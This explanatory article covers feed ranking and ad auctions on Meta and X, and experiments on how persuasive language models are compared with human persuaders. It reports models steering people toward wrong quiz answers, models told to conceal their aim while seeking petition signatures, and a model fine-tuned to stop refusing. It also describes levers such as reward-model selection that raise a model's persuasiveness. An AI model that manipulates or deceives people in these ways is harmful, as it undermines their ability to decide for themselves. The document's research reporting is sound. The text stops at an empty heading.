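# AI persuasion in social media feeds and advertising

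## How platforms choose posts and ads, and what counts as persuasion

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts with advertisements between them. Feeds are normally free to use, and the money comes from advertisers, who pay for a chance to change what people buy, install or believe. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

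As someone scrolls, feed ranking software selects and orders the posts, and an ad auction selects the ad for each gap between them. Neither process has to involve language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write and converse. But language models can cheaply produce many variations of persuasive wording, and wording affects the results of both ranking and auctions. How far AI can persuade people on these platforms therefore depends partly on how the platforms select posts and ads.

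### How a feed gets its order

A person who opens Facebook usually has more unread posts than they could look at in one sitting. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, explains how the system orders them. It first gathers posts from the friends, pages and groups that the person follows, leaving out those flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500. Other models then predict whether the person would scroll past each remaining post, open it in full screen, or follow a link to an outside website and stay there for some time. The system combines the predictions into one relevance score per post and sorts the posts by score, with some mixing so that several videos do not appear in a row.

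The predictions are based on records of past behaviour, such as how many seconds a user spent on status updates in the last 14 days, or how often in the past week they quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts. In a longer account of Facebook's ranking, Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models. Most predict visible actions such as clicking, commenting, sharing and watching. A few draw on surveys that ask users whether a post was "worth your time". Facebook inserts recommended posts from outside the user's connections after the scoring, and inserts ads last.

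Engagement usually means measured user activity, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and watching. Some researchers leave out viewing time or clicks, so a rise in engagement in one study may not be comparable to a rise in another.

Meta names its predictions but not how much each one counts. X has gone further. In August 2026 it published the code behind its "For You" feed together with the weights. Candidate posts come from accounts that the user follows and from a search across the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models, in this case one adapted from the language model Grok-1) then estimates the probability that the user will take each of a long list of actions on each post. X gives the formula that combines them:

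score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The weights below are from the August release, as listed in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 each |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
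| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. It doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already received. Many readers of the code misunderstood this, divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5), and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct them. The report weight is so large because a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, and with a small weight it would never affect the ranking.

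Suppose, as an invented example, that a user follows a museum, which posts a photograph of a painting. The model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". The score is 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.043, or about 0.057. A stranger posts that people who visit museums are snobs. For this post, the model predicts a 4% chance of a like, 4% for a reply, 0.2% for "not interested" and 0.01% for a report, which gives 0.020 + 0.200 − 0.086 − 0.023, or about 0.110. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which lowers this one to 0.083. The insult still ranks above the painting, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to mark it "not interested". It ranks higher because the user is four times as likely to reply, and a reply earns the same weight whether it contains thanks or abuse.

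Several other adjustments follow the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, describes how the system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35 of them. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which prevents one account from filling the screen. For original posts between two people who follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20. The system can also lift one post from little-known accounts to around fifteenth place.

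These numbers can change. By early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had reached −55.72, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and it says such posts earn nothing for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this last change was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected more broadly that nobody outside the company can check that the published code is the code that runs. The general design is safer to rely on than these details, and it closely resembles the one Meta describes.

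### How an ad wins its place

An advertiser on Meta's platforms starts by choosing an objective (visits to a website, say, or purchases), an audience and the content of the ad. Each time a user is about to reach an advertising slot, the system collects the ads that could go there and holds an auction among them. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) names the three ingredients. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this user is to take that action. Ad quality is a further score, which falls when people hide the ad or when its language looks sensational. Put together:

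total value = bid × estimated action rate + a term for quality

The ad with the highest total value appears. That value depends as much on the prediction as on the bid, so the highest bidder does not always win, as Instagram tells its users.

An invented example, which leaves quality aside, shows how wording can decide which ad is shown. Ad A's owner bids $10 for each purchase, and the model predicts that 0.2% of the people who see the ad will buy, so its value per showing is $10 × 0.002, or $0.020. Ad B's owner bids only $4, but its predicted rate is 0.6%, so its value is $0.024 and it wins the slot. If A's owner then rewrites the text and the prediction rises to 0.25%, A's value rises to $0.025 and it wins instead. With the old text, A's owner would have had to bid more than $12 per purchase to win.

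The new wording makes each person who sees the ad somewhat more likely to buy, and it also gets the ad shown to people who would otherwise have seen B. Persuasive wording can lower the price as well. The Markup quotes Facebook telling advertisers that "more relevant ads often cost less and see more results". In a real campaign the change would be more gradual than in the example, because an ad enters a great many auctions, with a different prediction for each user, and wins only some of them.

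Wording affects who sees an ad as well as how many people do. The platform's predictions depend partly on the text and images, so two ads with identical audience settings can reach different people. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had language models write ads for particular groups, and the text alone moved delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%. This matters more as advertisers give up manual control, as in Meta's automated campaigns, where the audience an advertiser describes is largely a suggestion.

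The auction favors ads with a higher predicted purchase rate. Text can raise that rate by changing people's minds or by catching the eye of people who were going to buy anyway, and the formula can't distinguish between the two.

### Attention, clicks, purchases and what lies beyond them

When people say an ad or a post "works", they can mean at least five different outcomes. In an invented example, a shoe shop shows an ad to 100,000 people and withholds it from another 100,000 who are similar in every way.

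| Outcome | Result among the 100,000 who saw the ad | How anyone finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 30,000 pause on the ad | The app times it |
| Click | 1,000 tap the link | The app logs it at once |
| Purchase | 50 buy shoes | The shop reports it back, sometimes days later |
| Incremental purchase | 10 buy who would not have bought otherwise | Comparison with the other group, where 40 buy |
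| Benefit to the user | 6 of those 10 are glad they bought | Only by asking, and preferably some weeks later |

The click-through rate, clicks divided by showings, is 1%. The shop would probably count all 50 purchases as conversions, the industry's term for the actions an advertiser pays to obtain. The incremental effect, the change that the ad itself caused, is 10 purchases. Four of those ten extra buyers would have been better off without the ad.

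Platforms train their models mainly on outcomes from the top of the table, more because of the data available than because of anyone's intentions. A prediction model learns from past cases in which the outcome is known. Within seconds of showing a post or ad, the platform has data on attention and clicks. The shoe campaign produces a thousand examples of a click but only fifty of a purchase. Purchases also happen on the shop's own website, where the platform has to recognise the person again. This became harder in April 2021, when a privacy change by Apple removed most of the device identifiers that Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a sale. Advertisers can still ask the platform to aim for purchases. Meta's *Bidding*, a guide for developers, separates the goal that delivery aims at from the event that the advertiser pays for.

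Incremental purchases are harder to measure because a person either saw the ad or did not, and no one can observe what they would have done otherwise. The company has to compare large groups of people who did and did not see the ad. If 50 people buy in the group that saw it and 40 buy in the group that did not, the shop cannot tell whether the ad had any effect, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9.5 (the square root of 90). With groups four times the size, the expected gap would be 40 and the chance variation about 19, which is only just convincing. A company can run such a test occasionally to check a campaign, but it cannot measure incremental purchases for each showing of an ad as it can measure clicks.

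Platforms can credit ads with far more conversions than the ads caused. PPC Land cites one test in which Meta's automated campaigns caused only 17% of the conversions that Meta credited to them. Other advertisers may see quite different figures, but one would expect some overcounting from a system that searches for likely buyers, because some of them would have bought without seeing the ad.

Meta offers advertisers a tool for comparing ads. It splits an audience into separate groups and shows each group a different ad. Within each group, however, the delivery system still chooses the people it predicts will respond. As El Fraihi and colleagues point out, the result reflects both the appeal of the message and the platform's choice of audience, so the comparison is not a true randomised experiment on persuasion.

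Platforms have the least evidence about whether a post benefits the user. Meta treats a share as a sign that someone valued a post but acknowledges that no single prediction measures value perfectly, which is a reason to combine many predictions and add surveys. Whether the combination measures value well enough has to be tested, and 404 Media (2026) reports on a study that found X's feed prioritized engagement.

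### Persuasion and manipulation

For the experiments, persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Attention and clicks don't count on their own, and neither does a purchase that would have happened anyway. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, draw the distinction more exactly in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They treat persuasion as influence that a person could in principle resist, unlike coercion, where a threat leaves no real choice. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by offering relevant facts, sound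 reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts for making decisions), and in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves.

Both definitions concern the method of influence, so rational persuasion can still lead to harm. A parent persuaded by good evidence to serve a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to it. Manipulation can have good results, but El-Sayed and colleagues follow a common view in ethics that it is still wrong in itself, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. They also acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice because much ordinary persuasion contains both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about their body in the same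 session.

Three invented ads show where the definitions give a clear answer and where they do not.

The first ad accurately lists a pair of running shoes at $80 at this shop and $95 at two named competitors. Price is relevant to the decision, and a buyer can check it. This is rational persuasion, and it still would be if a language model had tried a thousand phrasings to find the one that sold the most shoes, as long as that phrasing was an honest comparison. If the shop adds $20 for delivery and the ad leaves this out, each listed price is still correct, but the ad misrepresents which shop is cheaper.

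In the second ad, a clock beside the words "offer ends soon" counts down from ten minutes to zero, then starts again. The clock gives buyers a false belief about the deadline and uses a well-known bias, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. It also gives people less time to compare prices or reconsider. The ad therefore meets every part of the definition of manipulation. A clock that showed a real deadline would be harder to classify, because the deadline is a relevant fact even though the countdown uses the same bias.

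The third ad is for a cashmere jumper. Its price and description are accurate, and it appears at one in the morning to people whose recent activity suggests that they feel low. Nobody acquires a false belief, but El-Sayed and colleagues note that taking advantage of someone's emotions can be manipulative without deceiving them. Low mood is neither a bias nor a heuristic, though, so a strict reader of their definition might not count the ad as manipulative. An older definition, which they quote from Susser and colleagues, covers exploiting "decision-making vulnerabilities" more broadly and fits the case better. It is probably most useful to ask how the mood contributes to the sale. If it makes people worse at judging whether they want a jumper, and the sale depends on that, the ad is manipulative. An ad for a counselling service could use the same timing because the mood makes the offer relevant.

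A reviewer who read only the text of the jumper ad would find nothing wrong with it. Perhaps no one chose its timing, either. If tired or unhappy people buy more jumpers at night, a model trained on purchases can learn to predict more sales at that hour. The ad will then win more auctions at night, without anyone having mentioned mood or written code that refers to it. Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional and covert, so on their account it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated the buyer. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output does not have this requirement and depends only on how the influence is likely to work on the recipient.

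## Chatbots against professional persuaders

Experiments that randomly assign people to a persuader can separate the effect of a message from the choice of audience, which Meta's tool for comparing ads cannot do. In the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, each participant chats by text with either a language model or another person, and the researchers measure how much the conversation changes the participant's opinions or whether it gets them to act.

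Outperforming people with no persuasive skill and no reason to try would be weak evidence that an AI is persuasive, so researchers have recruited stronger opponents and paid them for results.

### Paid amateurs

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to compare human persuaders with a language model. Each quiz taker answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner's task was to steer them towards one of the two answers, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

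Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Claude's lead began at about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each further question, apparently because people who had noticed that one of Claude's answers was wrong trusted it less afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders. The humans were ordinary online participants who wrote about 14 words per chat, against Claude's 70. A skilled person making a serious effort might have done much better.

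### The contest with experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility with four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on scales from 0 to 100, had a conversation, and then rated it again. Their conversation partner, chosen at random, was a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The neutral chats were the control for every effect measured. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. Conversations lasted between two and ten turns, with a median of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus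 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by giving information.

The human experts could win cash bonuses of £1,000, choose their issues and research them in advance. The debaters, who had competed at world championships, each held about five practice conversations with real participants before the contest. The canvassers, who raise money for charities by talking to people, earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

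| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited online | 132 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

One percentage point (pp) here is one point on the 0–100 scale. The canvassers moved opinions 6.9 pp further than the neutral chat did, about half of the AI's effect. Human persuaders within each group differed little in skill, and none did better than the AI.

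The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. It narrowed the gap but did not close it. The 4.6 pp figure in the table pools the experiments. Compared only with the AI conversations in the same experiment, the uncoached debaters were 6.0 pp behind, so the coaching may have helped more than the table suggests.

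In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points. This counts against the suspicion that the contest favoured facts, which language models have in abundance, over the human strengths of storytelling and listening.

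The setting put the humans at some disadvantage. They had to write to strangers, and they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Salespeople, politicians or friends might do better, and so might the same canvassers in person. The participants were also volunteers who earned about £12 an hour, and few advertisers can count on the kind of attention they gave.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

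The unrestricted AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. The elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI limited to about the debaters' speed and message length, with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per message.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day to bring the overall average back to the target:

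word limit for the day = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of planned conversations already collected, and M is the AI's average length so far. If 40% of the conversations are complete and the AI has averaged 60 words against a target of 51, the next day's limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

At this pace the AI lost 4.2 percentage points of its effect and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were champions and had trained against it. Its lead seems to have come from saying more in the same number of turns. But the test changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

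Longer messages have room for more factual claims. An automated system identified every checkable claim in a conversation and checked it by searching the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

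Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered ratings for strong arguments and learning something new by about 12 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only six or seven points.

The researchers varied volume directly, so the evidence that it matters is strong. The evidence that the number of claims drives persuasion is weaker, because nobody varied it while holding everything else constant, and averages for 13 groups can correlate for other reasons. Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did when both were in the same analysis. Liu and colleagues had linked part of Claude's lead in the quiz experiment to words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", but in the contest with experts, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did and was still more persuasive.

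Each extra claim also adds less persuasion than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tripling of the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion, so going from 12 claims to 37 would help about as much as going from 4 to 12. When restricted, the AI wrote less than a fifth as many words per message but kept roughly 70% of its effect. However, it still usually had several turns to answer a person's objections. An ad in a feed is often only a sentence or two long and gets no reply, which leaves little room for the volume that gave AI its lead over the experts.

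Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

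The participants therefore responded about equally to rational persuasion and to claims that misled them. Even true claims may not always persuade rationally. Each claim might add some weight to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering what is in it. The data do not show which of these happened.

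### Donations, and what remained months later

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether participants would give money, which costs them something, unlike changing an opinion in a survey. The charity was Save the Children, chosen to suit the human persuaders, who were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

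Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points (pp) of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp, or about 7 pence. The difference was 14.7 pp, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation) of 11.3 to 18.1. The AI increased the share of people who gave something by 6.0 pp, and those who gave donated 12.9 pp more of the bonus.

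This was a bigger lead than the AI had on opinions, and it involved real money. But the amounts were tiny and came from a bonus the researchers had supplied. The experiment did not test large or regular donations from people's own savings, which would be much harder to get.

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policy positions again.

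| Effect on opinions among those who returned | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

The AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero (interval 0.4 to 3.3 pp), while the humans' remaining effect was not. About four and a half months after their conversations, people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people donated. The researchers had registered plans for the original experiments but not for this follow-up.

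Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points were real persuasion, but it is weaker for the eleven points that disappeared, which could be a mixture of real persuasion that faded and answers that people never quite meant.

The fading matters more to an advertiser trying to improve a brand's reputation, which requires a lasting effect, than to one trying to make a sale. A customer can buy within minutes of the conversation, and the shop still has the sale even if the customer's enthusiasm is gone by the following month.

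### Signing without a change of mind

A second set of experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured both opinions and actions. The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults for conversations with language models about eight real petitions at a time, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim, and explained the experiment to everyone afterwards.

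To count as having signed, a participant had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press the button. They could stop at any point. An advertiser would call this a conversion, though a low-commitment one, since it takes only a minute and leads to some future emails.

In the first experiment, persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 pp compared with neutral ones. In the second, which used newer models and different instructions, they raised it by 19.7 pp. After persuasive conversations, people in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation and were 11.3 pp more likely to leave money with it when they could switch to another charity. They clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that earned the organisation money, but that result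 depended heavily on a single petition about child poverty.

The researchers then compared different versions of the AI persuader. The versions that changed people's opinions most did not produce the most signatures, though they should have if changing opinions is what makes people act. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

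With so few versions to compare, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation. The difference in how one strategy ranked on the two measures is more convincing evidence of a gap. Instructions to give facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 pp. Asking people to plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 pp. Leading them through a series of growing commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, raised it by 20.6 pp. An AI that could choose freely among all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 pp.

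Some of these methods are closer to manipulation than listing facts is. A series of commitments works partly because people dislike being inconsistent, and another strategy was to have people imagine regretting that they had not acted. Both can be used without making a false statement or giving the person a better reason to support the petition.

The number of facts an AI gives is therefore a poor guide to whether it can get people to act. The donation experiment does not contradict this, because its AI gave facts specifically about what donating would achieve. Knowing what a pound buys gives someone who already agrees that child poverty is bad a reason to donate, whereas facts about why it is bad may change a sceptic's opinion.

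The participants' earlier opinions help to explain the gap. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the main results. It is plausible, though, because someone who already opposes facial recognition has little room to oppose it more but may never have signed a petition.

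### Selling to people who already want to buy

Ad auctions favour people who are already interested in a product, such as someone who has spent the evening looking at running shoes. These people are more like the petition's supporters than its sceptics. If the petition results carry over to shopping, a conversational AI would make most of its extra sales by getting willing customers to complete a purchase, whether or not it could also change which product they wanted.

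The petition experiments had a control group, so their count of extra signatures excludes those that people would have given anyway. A shop that counted every purchase after a chat would overstate the AI's effect by including customers who would have bought anyway, as platforms can with ads.

The most direct evidence from shopping comes from *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which reports a trial of an AI sales agent on 100 websites. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells and operates the agent. The trial had no independent statistical review and no public registration. The paper also gives two different figures, 10% and 7%, for how far the AI could fall short of human staff and still count as matching them.

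Twenty of the sites already had people answering customers by live chat. Of the visitors who chatted with the AI, 11.26% went on to buy, book or leave their details, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. The AI cost $0.06 per conversation and the staff $3.40. The two chat windows looked different before visitors typed anything, so they may have attracted different kinds of customer. Taken at face value, the result shows that the AI was much cheaper than the staff but no more persuasive, unlike in the contests over opinions and donations. This may be because many people who open a chat with a shop need a question answered more than they need persuading.

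Customers in that trial knew they were talking to an AI, while participants in the contest with experts did not. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 field experiment in which automated callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but their success fell by about 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were machines. More recent work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

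Choi and colleagues studied calls asking people to repay overdue debts. Few people welcome such a call, whereas a customer may already want to renew a loan on good terms. A Chinese lender had AI callers handle nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding and passed larger ones to human callers within six days. The researchers compared debts just below and just above that threshold. After about a month, the lender had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount on debts left to the AI, and after a year the gap was still around 5 percentage points. The gap was widest for borrowers with poor credit scores, who probably found repayment hardest.

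In a separate randomised test on larger debts, the AI made the calls for the first few days before humans took over. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise repayment in a first conversation with the AI than in one with a human, and they broke promises made to the AI more often. A year later, those who had started with the AI had still repaid slightly less.

These callers followed a script in an obviously synthetic voice, and the cases date from 2021 and 2022, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a current language model would do. One explanation Choi and colleagues offer is that people may feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, which could be true however good the script is. This would matter little when the customer pays immediately, but much more when the sale depends on something they have agreed to do later.

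## What makes a language model more persuasive

The AI persuaders that outdid debaters and canvassers were leading commercial models instructed to persuade by giving information. Their success could have come from the models' size, their training, or the instructions. The cause matters because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, while a small team can retrain a downloaded model and anyone can write instructions.

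*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest attempt to separate the factors that make a language model more persuasive. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues in total. The experiments included 42,357 different people, but the published total is 76,977 participants because some people joined more than one experiment. Persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions about 9 percentage points further than neutral ones.

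The researchers chose at random which model each participant interacted with, which persuasion strategy the model's instructions described, whether the model had personal information about the participant and, in the later experiments, whether it had extra training in persuasion. This let them estimate the effect of each factor separately.

| Change | Added persuasion (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
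| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Instruction to give information | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
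| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

### Size

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is a common measure of size. The largest model in the experiments, Grok-3, used an estimated 60,000 times as much as the smallest. But commercial models also differ in their post-training, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular aim, and developers rarely disclose what it involved. To isolate size, the researchers took ten openly available models and gave them all the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The results for these models fit a simple line:

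effect in pp ≈ 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(C)

Here C is training compute in units of 10²¹ operations. Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) has a C of about 36,450. The formula gives an effect of 8.8 pp for this model, and the measured effect was 8.7 pp. Because the effect depends on the logarithm of C, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.83 pp. The table's figure of 1.59 comes from a similar line fitted to all the models, including the commercial ones.

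Among the commercial models alone, size had no clear relation to persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 pp and Grok-3 by 9.1 pp, although Grok-3 probably used more than ten times the compute. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the later one, moved opinions by 8.6 pp. The gap between the two versions is larger than the 3.2 pp that the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The comparison shows how much post-training can matter, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the versions, so it can't identify which part of post-training made the difference.

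*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were about equal, and Grok 4 was the least persuasive. The order was mostly the same on both issues tested. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size, so the controlled comparison of ten open models is still the better evidence on that.

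### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 conversations selected for changing opinions more than expected. This had no detectable effect on persuasion.

The other method left the persuader unchanged and added a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. The researchers built it by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how persuaded the person would be at the end. During a live chat, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies to each message (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

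A standard approximation for this kind of selection shows what limits the gain from one reply:

gain ≈ i × r × σ

The spread σ is how much the candidates differ in actual persuasiveness, and the correlation r is how well the scores track those differences. The factor i is how far the best of several random draws typically lies above the average, about 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20, so writing more candidates helps only a little. If a model's replies all resemble one another, picking the highest-scoring one gains almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models gained so little for this reason, since their developers' training tends to make answers more consistent.

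The smallest model in this experiment gained the most:

| Model | Effect without reward model (pp) | Effect with reward model (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 11.5 |

With the scorer's help, a model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The small model evidently wrote good replies some of the time, and the scorer picked them out. But the scorer was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was not small. Building the scorer also took tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion. A smaller scorer, or one built with less data, might work nearly as well, but this experiment did not include one.

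Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about imitation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments to teach it to prefer the stronger. Their 835 US participants read single texts on ten issues. Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the model trained only on conspiracy websites, and the final stage had no detectable further effect.

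The models' different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. A model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website has more to gain from good examples than one trained on ordinary conversation. The measurements may also have been too insensitive, since texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, whereas single messages from similar models clearly changed opinions in the *Science* study. Training a model to prefer stronger arguments is a different technique from scoring a dozen finished replies, so the failure of that training here is only weak evidence against the reward model.

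### Instructions and personal information

Of the eight persuasion strategies in the *Science* study, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's own moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, both techniques that human campaigners use, did worse than that plain instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion, consistent with the later contest against experts. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that the effect of the instruction to supply facts and evidence depended on the model.

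Personalisation had a small effect, and no method added as much as 1 pp. In some conversations, the model's instructions included the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. In others, the training or the reward model also used details such as age, education and party. The interval in the table rules out a large average benefit from this kind of information, at least for political conversations.

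Personal data could be more useful in advertising than in these conversations. A chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what the person writes, so the experiments compared more tailoring with less, whereas an ad gets no reply to adapt to. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the reader were more persuasive than generic ones. Platforms also have records of what people looked at and bought, which may predict purchases better than age or political party does. They use those records to choose who sees an ad, which none of these experiments tested.

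### More persuasive and less accurate

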